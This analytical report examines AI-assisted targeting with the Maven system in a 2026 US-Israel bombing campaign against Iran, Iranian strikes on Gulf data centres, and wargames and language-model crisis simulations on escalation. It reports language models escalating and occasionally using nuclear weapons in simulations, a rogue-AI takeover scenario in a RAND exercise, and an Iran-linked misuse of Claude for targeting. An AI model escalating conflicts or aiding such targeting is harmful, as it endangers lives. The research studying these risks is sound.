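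People still confirmed or rejected the software's labels, chose among its proposals and gave the orders. Political leaders decided to start the war and set its aims. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target, without saying how carefully. RUSI warns that the technology may end up driving the decisions when people and machines work at such different speeds. Officials blamed human error, not AI, for the worst known mistake, a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 170 people.

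Public evidence of Maven's efficiency includes US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures the number of people needed to process targets and doesn't cover what the strikes achieve. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in Iran.

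The Pentagon has expanded Maven anyway, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Claude's part in it was ending by then. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's switch to other models after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

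### The scale of the bombing

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The first-day count probably overstates Maven's speed, because the attackers chose when to start and could prepare much of the target list in advance.

The later pace is a better guide. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), US forces had struck more than 11,000 targets by March 28. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures suggest that the rate fell to roughly 200 a day after March 28.

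The White House classed 1,450 of the 13,000 targets, about 11%, as part of Iran's industrial base. Another 2,000 or so were command posts and similar sites, and 1,500 were air defences. *Targeting Defence-Industrial Ecosystem*, a study from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that the attackers hit some factories on the first day but concentrated on air defences, leaders and missile launchers. They stepped up their attacks on industry about a week later, once they controlled the air over Tehran and western Iran.

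A "target" in these counts is probably much smaller than a factory. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts more than 80 missile and drone industry sites that Israel and the United States attacked between 2024 and 2026, plus dozens of supporting sites. To reach 1,450 targets in 38 days, the White House was presumably counting individual buildings. Its total is therefore weak evidence of how many production lines the attackers stopped, though it is good evidence of how much they bombed.

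### The claim of 90% destruction

In April the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that American strikes had "finished completely destroying" Iran's defence industry. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the war had destroyed 90% of the industry and that Iran could not rebuild for years.

The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that American intelligence agencies put the setback at months, not years, and that two people familiar with the intelligence called Cooper's testimony inconsistent with it. One estimate was that Iran could fully restore its ability to attack with drones in as little as six months. A US official said Iran had beaten every timeline the agencies had set for its recovery.

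Israel had made the same kind of mistake before. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post described three rounds of attacks on Iran's missile industry:

| Attack | Missile and industrial targets hit | What Israel expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20 | A setback of a year or more | Production back at full pace by early 2025 |
| June 2025 | About 100 | A setback of several years | Missile stock up from about 1,300 to 2,500 by February 2026 |
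| February to April 2026 | More than 2,600 | A setback of years | Israeli officials shocked by the speed of recovery |

According to the newspaper, the Israeli military concluded after each round that it needed to hit more targets. Software that can produce thousands of targets makes it much easier to act on this conclusion, whether or not it is correct.

FDD's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Ballistic Missile Production Capacity?* (2026), by an analyst who favours a hard line on Iran, points out that the newspaper behind the August report published no separate evidence for its claim. There was also no significant public evidence that Iran had rebuilt its main plants or moved them underground. Israeli officials who warn of a fast recovery may be preparing the case for another attack. FDD still takes the August report seriously because Iran's recovery had forced Israel to revise its estimates after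 the two earlier rounds.

Lamson, a former CIA analyst, is more sceptical of a recovery. In October he described the damage to Iran's missile and drone industry as severe and suspected that Iran was mostly assembling missiles from finished parts stored before the war. He thought Iran could perhaps make hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones this way without repairing its factories.

### Stockpiles, launchers and production

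Iran could have plenty of missiles but either no working factory or too few launchers to fire them. These two cases would mean different things for the success of the bombing.

In May 2026, classified American assessments found that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missile stock, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iran had also regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. American commanders had chosen to seal many of the entrances instead of destroying the missiles inside, because they had few bombs that could reach that deep and wanted to keep some for possible wars in Asia. Some of Iran's apparent recovery therefore came from digging out these entrances rather than from factory production.

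Iran's drone stocks fell much further. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* cites US assessments that Iran had about 40% of its prewar drones left, largely because it had fired so many.

Attacks on Iran's launchers affected the fighting in March more than attacks on its factories did. Iran's rate of fire dropped after the first few days, and on March 10 Hegseth pointed to its lowest daily number of launches so far. MP-IDSA took this partly as a sign of declining production, but acknowledged that Iran might be saving its missiles. Declining production is an unlikely cause, because Iran still had well over a thousand missiles in store. FDD more plausibly attributes the drop to aircraft attacking Iran's limited number of launchers whenever they came out of their underground bases. Even so, Iran kept about 70% of its mobile launchers and was still firing in the last hours before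 the ceasefire.

The latest estimate, from November 2026, is that Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its prewar rate. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* and Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, both attribute this figure to a Western official who spoke to Bloomberg. Croucher adds that the largest missile plants were still out of action, and that Iran relied on parts it had stored or could buy abroad.

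| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile stockpile | About 70% of prewar level | May 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Mobile launchers | About 70% of prewar level | May 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Drone stockpile | About 40% of prewar level | June 2026 | CSIS |
| Ballistic missiles remaining | 1,500 to 2,500 | November 2026 | Croucher |
| Ballistic missile production | Up to 50 a month, about half the prewar rate | November 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |

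The stockpile figures are fairly consistent. If Iran had 2,500 missiles before the war, 70% would be 1,750, which is within the November range. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) notes that American officials have low confidence in that range. The production figures are harder to reconcile. Iran would have had to add about 150 missiles a month to go from 1,300 to 2,500 in the eight months before the war, but the Bloomberg estimate implies a prewar rate of about 100, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

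Cooper's 90% figure and an output of half the prewar rate could both be roughly true if he was counting damaged facilities, because Iran could still assemble missiles from stored parts in its remaining workshops. His conclusion that Iran could not rebuild for years is much harder to defend. The November estimate does support the Israeli military's weaker claim, made in August, that the war had stopped Iran from rebuilding at its prewar scope and pace.

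It is too early to say that Iran's industry has recovered. The stored parts will run out, so production could fall even without another attack unless Iran repairs its plants or finds enough parts abroad. However, Western intelligence assessments reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* suggest that some key weapons factories survived. In November, President Trump was still saying that nearly 85% of Iran's manufacturing had been destroyed.

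### What faster targeting could not do

The Allies attacked the German fuel plant at Leuna 22 times in a year to keep it mostly shut. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's missile and drone industries for about 40 days. When they stopped in April, the rate of attack in the repair formula fell to zero, and Iran could repair its plants undisturbed. A system that revises its target list within minutes helps an attacker return to a damaged factory sooner, but only while the attacker's government is willing to keep bombing.

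An attacker that finds targets faster also uses up its weapons faster, and its factories then limit the campaign. According to the Inquirer, the United States used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number it had left. It also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about ten times what it buys in a year, and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, over two years' production at 2025 rates. The Pentagon said it still had enough weapons for its missions, but replacing those it had used was likely to take years.

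As in Russia, the damage was hard to judge from above. CSIS says the extent of the damage underground is not publicly known. Software might mark a buried site as destroyed when its missiles were intact behind a sealed door. Whether Maven made this mistake is secret, but the gap between the official claims and the later intelligence shows that someone overestimated the damage.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, makes a broader criticism in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He argues that targeting systems generate as many valuable military targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting more of them, faster, will win the war. In his view, "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is mainly a criticism of the leaders, since nobody had used Maven to judge whether the war was a good idea.

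### Iran's strikes on data centres

Before dawn on March 1, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that firefighting caused water damage (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). About 60 of the company's cloud services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had trouble with banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

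Cloud companies normally spread their services across several buildings so that one can take over when another fails. This arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, as Christian explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and warned of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three weeks later, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again, Arab News reported in *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

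Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The suspicion had some basis, since American forces ran Claude on Amazon's cloud, which also hosts Maven. But US rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, and researchers cited in the Georgia Tech article knew of no such permission for the Gulf. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim.

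RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they did any military work. Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt American technology companies, or make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. The Georgia Tech article adds a simpler possible explanation, that the data centres were easy to hit. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and many of those that got through struck other civilian sites, such as airports and hotels.

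Iran's strikes on data centres evidently did not slow the bombing. American forces had struck more than 3,000 targets by March 6, a rate of over 400 a day.

Attacks on data centres continued on both sides. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. At about the same time, an Iranian news agency described big technology companies' sites in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure". On March 31 Iranian state media threatened many American firms, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and Palantir. The next day an Iranian drone reportedly hit another Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and on April 2 Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

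These strikes raise a civilian version of the entanglement problem. A bank and a military targeting system may use the same cloud company, and an attacker cannot tell from outside which building is running whose work, because cloud companies do not publish customer lists and can move work between regions. A military that bombs a data centre is therefore likely to harm bank customers and quite likely to miss its real target. RUSI notes that this makes it hard to judge whether such an attack is legal, since the law requires attackers to distinguish military sites from civilian ones and to weigh the military gain against the civilian harm.

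A country that relies on AI to choose its targets gives its opponent a reason to attack the data centres that run the AI. Some of these may be in countries that have so far stayed out of the war, or the opponent may believe they are.

### How the war widened

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Iran retaliated against at least 13 countries, according to the think tank Defense Priorities, and hit as many as 20 US installations, killing at least 18 American service members. Between February and May, Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates, more than at Israel. The Emirates closed its embassy in Tehran and carried out its own strikes, including one on an Iranian refinery. The break with the Emirates also hurt Iran's chances of rebuilding, because the Emirates had been its largest source of imports.

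Iran also halted most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the oil the world uses each day, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Both were also attacks on supply lines, and they probably spread the war's costs around the world more than the bombing of factories did.

A conditional two-week ceasefire, discussed in CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, interrupted the heavy bombing in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum intended to end the war and agreed to halt a round of tit-for-tat attacks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. This truce collapsed in July, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026)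 described a new truce in August. By late September negotiators were discussing a deal for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States to lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

The war has not ended. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that talks had stalled and that both sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. Iran has dropped its self-imposed 2,000-kilometre limit on the range of its missiles and threatened American bases in Europe.

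The attacks on industry apparently stopped in April, while attacks on ships and bases continued. In Ukraine, a pause in strikes on energy targets lasted only days. The April halt is some evidence that governments can stop even a very fast, AI-assisted campaign.

### How much of this was due to AI

The attacks on factories probably did not cause the first widening of the war, because Iran hit the Emirates and Bahrain within a day, before the attackers had turned their full attention to industry. The killing of its supreme leader was reason enough to retaliate. RUSI also leaves open the possibility that a junior commander, acting without central direction, ordered the data-centre strikes. If so, the attack on Iran's leaders may have weakened the control that could have limited its response.

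There is no comparable war without AI against which to measure Maven's effect. The United States and Israel struck leaders, air defences, launchers and factories in the same weeks, so nobody can tell how much of Iran's response was due to the strikes on industry, which made up 11% of American targets, let alone to the software that helped find those targets. AI probably allowed American forces to strike more targets in less time. Its effect on Iran's decisions is much less certain, because Iranian leaders could see the strikes but not how American officers had chosen the targets.

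There is also no public sign of a flash war. People on both sides appear to have ordered the attacks, and they agreed to several pauses. Iran may not have had anything like Maven, although CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that someone linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces. A war between two countries with similar systems could go very differently.

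Like Iraq in 1991, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show how a nuclear power would respond to the same bombing. The United States and Israel could attack Iran's leaders, command posts and factories at once with much less risk than they would have faced against Russia or China.

The three rounds of attacks since 2024 suggest a slower kind of escalation. In the debate over MAIM, David Abecassis feared that an attacker whose sabotage only caused delay would turn to something worse. Israel first hit 20 targets. Iran kept rebuilding, so Israel hit about 100 and then joined the United States in a war in which the two countries hit more than 2,600. AI makes the next, longer target list easier to produce, but it did not create this pattern, which began with a much smaller list. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that the speed of Iran's recovery would influence whether Israel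 attacked again.

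## Wargames and experiments with human players

In a wargame, players take the roles of officers or political leaders, receive news of an invented crisis and decide what to do. Researchers can put several groups through the same crisis and change one detail between groups. A real war doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun the war on Iran without Maven to see whether Iran would have responded differently.

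*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) points out that a game can show that an action is plausible but can't predict what a real government would do. If three out of four teams bomb a refinery, that doesn't mean a real government has a 75% chance of doing the same. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may take more risks than they would in a real crisis.

Players' comments while deciding are often more useful than their decisions, because they reveal what the players feared and which options they never considered. The researcher Yuna Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game leads players to new insights. Researchers have little other evidence about nuclear crises because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes, there have been no nuclear wars between states to study.

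Survey experiments are simpler than wargames. Hundreds of people read the same story, with one detail varied at random, and answer questions alone. Researchers can measure the average effect of that detail fairly precisely, but the respondents don't argue with colleagues or face the consequences of their earlier choices.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Many things could explain why Russia responded differently, so Lin-Greenberg designed a game in which only the type of aircraft changed.

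The players were 28 people with military experience, divided at random into seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

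All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the probability that those three would be the ones that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. Another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Players who had lost a crew thought such measures would look weak. Even so, they tried to limit the damage, and one team rejected a larger attack and chose to hit a single missile site.

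Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so the difference does not depend entirely on deaths.

Real leaders may be more cautious than the players who lost a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon decided against a retaliatory strike.

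These experiments are the best evidence that uncrewed systems can restrain escalation, but they test only one part of a campaign against industry, which is how a country responds when it loses a drone. The victim has to respond to what the drones hit. An attacker may feel little need for revenge after losing fifty drones over a refinery, but if another drone kills four workers there, the victim may feel much like the teams whose crews were killed.

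Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them. Another of his games suggested that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, reports his view that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, which then become more frequent but generally less intense. Space Daily quotes his book as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These extra options make it easier for leaders to stop before a conflict intensifies, but also easier to start one.

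*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the decision, but a president facing heavy losses in a long war might find the public less opposed to nuclear use than peacetime polls suggest.

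### How much autonomy players allow

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating describes taking part in a US–China wargame that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in Washington in autumn 2025. Congressional staff and China specialists played the Chinese generals who advise Xi Jinping. In the scenario, American and Chinese ships were crowding the waters around Taiwan, and a Chinese naval commander asked permission to switch on a new AI system.

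The system could coordinate the defences of every ship in the force, tell friend from foe and return fire faster than people could. It had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the people aboard. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy and moved towards a formal alliance with the island.

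Every group chose the same setting and kept it as the crisis grew. This is good evidence that people with this background are reluctant to give up control, even when they are told that a system is reliable. It is weaker evidence about Chinese officers. The players also had time to discuss the decision, while a crew with missiles approaching might have only seconds.

The game's designers scripted the malfunction, assuming that the system could fire without the order it was supposed to wait for, so the game can't show how often such systems fail. If 95% accuracy means one wrong identification in twenty, and the errors are independent, a system that makes twenty identifications still has a 64% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰).

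The Hoover Institution has run games on AI and escalation for several years. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes one in which 214 national security experts played through a fictional US–China crisis. The researchers also had language models simulate the players, and telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated results. Games with human players can capture the effects of temperament, which the models in that study could not.

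For their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong and her colleagues at RAND ran an earlier game with forces that had different mixes of people and machines. Some players tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Hoover's players treated autonomy as a risk to control, but in the RAND game it was also a way to signal resolve, which gave players a reason to increase it just as the crisis became more dangerous.

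The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate. The game was exploratory, so it shows only that such a sequence is possible.

RAND's players also gave some reason to think that crewed forces deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's results. If a country is unlikely to retaliate for the loss of a drone, an opponent has less to fear from attacking one. A government that sends only uncrewed forces to protect an ally's ports may therefore make a clash more likely, though less damaging. However, RAND adds that allies and opponents may not see the replacement of crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.

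In another game, the Center for a New American Security and Hoover asked experts what rules could prevent collisions between American and Chinese drones and uncrewed ships. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the players thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. This is practical because many accidents require mistakes on both sides, so a country can prevent some of them by reducing its own mistakes, even without an agreement.

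### Whether people believe an automated nuclear threat

In the RAND game, players used autonomy to make their threats more convincing. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this works with nuclear threats. Its survey experiments are set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft.

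In the first experiment, half of the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat, and whether Britain should join an attack anyway.

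Two groups of the British public took part in the experiment, and the second group read a milder version of the threat. British Members of Parliament then took part and read both versions.

| Sample | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant effect |
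| 117 MPs, 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The MPs thought a computer was no more likely than Putin to launch, but they were still less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the computer, which nobody can bargain with, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

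In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% still supported attacking the Russian forces, so automation did not make everyone back down. The public also thought an accidental launch was much more likely with the automated system, by over 13 percentage points, but the MPs did not. A leader who wants to appear dangerous might welcome that fear, but an accidental launch would also endanger the leader's own country.

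The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the system is on. As Horowitz has argued elsewhere, outsiders can't see how much autonomy a weapon has. A government could claim to have automated its response while keeping a person in charge. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automated system, Dead Hand, was designed to pass launch authority to an official in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership.

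Schwartz and Horowitz think their findings may also be relevant to conventional threats, which they did not test. For example, a country could announce that its missiles would launch automatically in response to any attack on its power grid. The threat would have to cover a stray drone or a transformer fire as well as a major raid, and a government that had made it might find a small attack much harder to ignore.

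### Attacks without a known author

Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents knew exactly who was threatening them, but in *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when leaders don't know. They ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times, with 50 players in all. The players were current or former senior officials, government staff and policy analysts, and they acted as the president's top security advisers in two-hour sessions.

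At the start, a cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories.

Before they knew this, the players' preferred responses depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks worldwide.

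These responses were incompatible, because sending forces towards Taiwan would probably end any chance of Chinese help against the AI. Beijing knew it had not launched the attack, so it would see the mobilisation as unprovoked. This would be inadvertent escalation, even though no government was behind the original attack.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But when players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses, including disruptive measures to prevent further attacks.

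The Republic of Agora (2025) describes another set of exercises, in which uncertainty about the attacker held players back in the scenarios involving China and Russia. They wanted to help people at home and deter further attacks without starting a full-scale war, but struggled to say what a proportional response would be. One player wanted a response that would cause "real pain to the Kremlin" and also calm the crisis. Another objected to retaliating with a cyberattack or covert operation because the public would never see it.

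That objection could matter a lot in a campaign against industry. A cyberattack that stops a port may seem a limited step to the attacker because it causes no physical destruction. If the victim's leaders feel they must be seen to respond, they may choose a physical strike, which the attacker would regard as a large escalation.

### AI as the opponent

In some recent games, AI plays the opponent. On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which a bipartisan group from two House committees defended the United States against an AI agent playing China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the exercise was named after the agent, which had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

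The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with China effectively quarantining Taiwan. Beijing wanted to slow the movement of American forces and create political pressure in the United States. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten areas, including ports, railways, airports and the AI systems that help run logistics. A side won an area if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

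Over three moves, the agent changed targets as the Americans revealed what they were protecting. It first disrupted ports for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept working. It then also targeted the commercial software and services that military transport depends on. Finally, it targeted AI-enabled logistics software to give shipment planners false information.

CSIS measured the agent's success mainly by how much time it gained for China. The attackers who bombed German fuel plants, by contrast, needed to reduce production for months. Closing a port for four days does little lasting damage, but the delay could matter if China is about to invade. American leaders would also have to decide whether the attack was a warning, a preparation for war or the start of one.

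CSIS overstates the result when it says the game demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing. It compares the agent's moves with past Chinese operations, but some resemblance was likely because the agent had learned from such operations. The rules also favored the agent, because the Americans had to cover ten areas while the agent could concentrate on any they left open.

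Red Kraken is also weak evidence about escalation, because the American players chose where to defend and did not have to decide whether to retaliate against China's own ports or networks. RAND's "Inverted Rook" game examined a related problem, attacks on American infrastructure during a war abroad. According to The Sociable, the game led RAND to recommend that the government prepare to look after people at home while preparing its forces to deploy.

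An AI opponent can be cautious if its designers reward caution. In a November 2025 wargame, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the AI kept up military, economic and legal pressure over five turns but stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat.

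Experts on Russia thought the AI's behaviour was recognisable in many ways but too calm and logical. Two likely reasons are that its instructions penalised escalation and that they described Russia's institutions in detail but not Putin's personality. The AI still put pressure on the human players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coastguard ships and staged media footage, and the attachés split over whether to press on or hold back.

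Rehearsing an attack on a rival's industry in a wargame against an AI opponent is risky because the AI may not behave as the rival would. If it has a built-in preference for restraint, planners may wrongly conclude that they can bomb several refineries without a serious response. In other simulated crises, chatbots have readily threatened to use nuclear weapons. Planners would need to know which of the AI's tendencies reflect the rival's real behaviour and which come from the software.

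### Restraint that looks like weakness

The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a much more violent game. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) reports on 106 playthroughs in which a person played the United States and AI played its allies and opponents. The scenario began with a Russian move into a Baltic state and limited Russian nuclear use. Crises in Korea and over Taiwan followed.

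At the first of three decisions, half of the players chose to escalate, with a clear preference for conventional weapons even after Russia had used nuclear weapons. The opponents generally kept fighting at the same intensity. They took the limited American response as a sign that the United States feared nuclear war and lacked resolve. At later decisions, players often preferred to continue at the same level, although they had only low to moderate hope that this would work.

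Experts also played the opponents, and continuing the campaign against them had mixed results. China and Russia eased off at first, though Russia did so only to gain time to regroup. By the last move, North Korea was trying to end its war, but Russia launched a new campaign to take Kyiv. China invaded Taiwan and used a few nuclear weapons against American ships, sinking an aircraft carrier. Buchanan and colleagues found no course of action that consistently worked better than the others.

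These results suggest that restraint alone may not keep a campaign limited. The victim may take the attacker's restraint as an offer to negotiate, as intended, or as proof that it can safely hit back harder. A choice in one war can also affect another. In the game, the decision to answer Russia's nuclear use with only conventional weapons encouraged America's opponents in Asia to take more risks.

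A Taiwan game that varied only whether the United States bombed mainland China would be especially useful, since many of the factories that supply Chinese forces are there. The Livermore results can't isolate the effect of such bombing because they combine attacks on many kinds of target, and Chinese leaders in the game were also watching wars in Europe and Korea. The sunken carrier therefore doesn't establish that attacks on Chinese industry lead to nuclear use, or that avoiding them prevents it.

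In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, a study that drew on the war in Ukraine, most players also felt drawn to escalate as the conflict neared a regional war, even though they thought they were unlikely to gain an advantage. Together with the Livermore results, this suggests that people may escalate because they dislike the alternatives, without a clear idea of how escalating will help them win.

### Why the results differ

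| Game | What the attack hit | Deaths | Was the attacker known? | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, drone version | An unarmed drone | None | Yes | None of four teams proposed strikes |
| Lin-Greenberg, crewed version | A reconnaissance plane | 4 | Yes | All three teams proposed strikes |
| Robot Insurgency, first half | Vehicles, robots, water and power | 26 | No | Disagreed about whether to confront China or work with it |
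| Livermore, first decision | A Baltic state, with limited nuclear use | Not specified | Yes | Half escalated, mostly with conventional weapons |

Lin-Greenberg's two versions differ in only one respect, so they alone can show what caused a difference in results. The other games had different players, rules and stakes. Still, the players' discussions suggest that deaths affect how strongly people want to respond, and that knowing who attacked determines whether they can agree on a target.

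Players cared about a destroyed object mainly because of what might be attacked next. A Predator was replaceable, but leaving its loss unanswered might endanger a crewed aircraft. The players in Robot Insurgency similarly wanted to know which systems the attackers could reach next. Damage to a factory might therefore provoke a strong response even if it was easy to repair, because the owners would expect the attackers to return.

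Within days, a campaign against industry could go from a cyberattack on ports that kills nobody and can't be traced with certainty to missile strikes that kill refinery workers and plainly come from one country. Leaders who had spent the first week arguing about who was responsible might suddenly agree on who it was and on the need for revenge.

These games also cover very few decisions. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to one incident in half an hour, and the Robot Insurgency players met twice. Russia's leaders have had more than two years to get used to attacks on their refineries, and Ukraine's have had longer to get used to attacks on their power grid. A two-hour game can hardly test whether people in that position become more patient or more willing to take risks.

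## Simulated crises played by language models

Language models can play the leaders on every side of a crisis for dozens of turns, far longer than most human players have time for. Officers already use such models to help draft plans, as they did in the war on Iran. If a model tends to favour harsher steps, a commander could receive them as routine advice.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later researchers have copied. One model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences.

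The team tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base), Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

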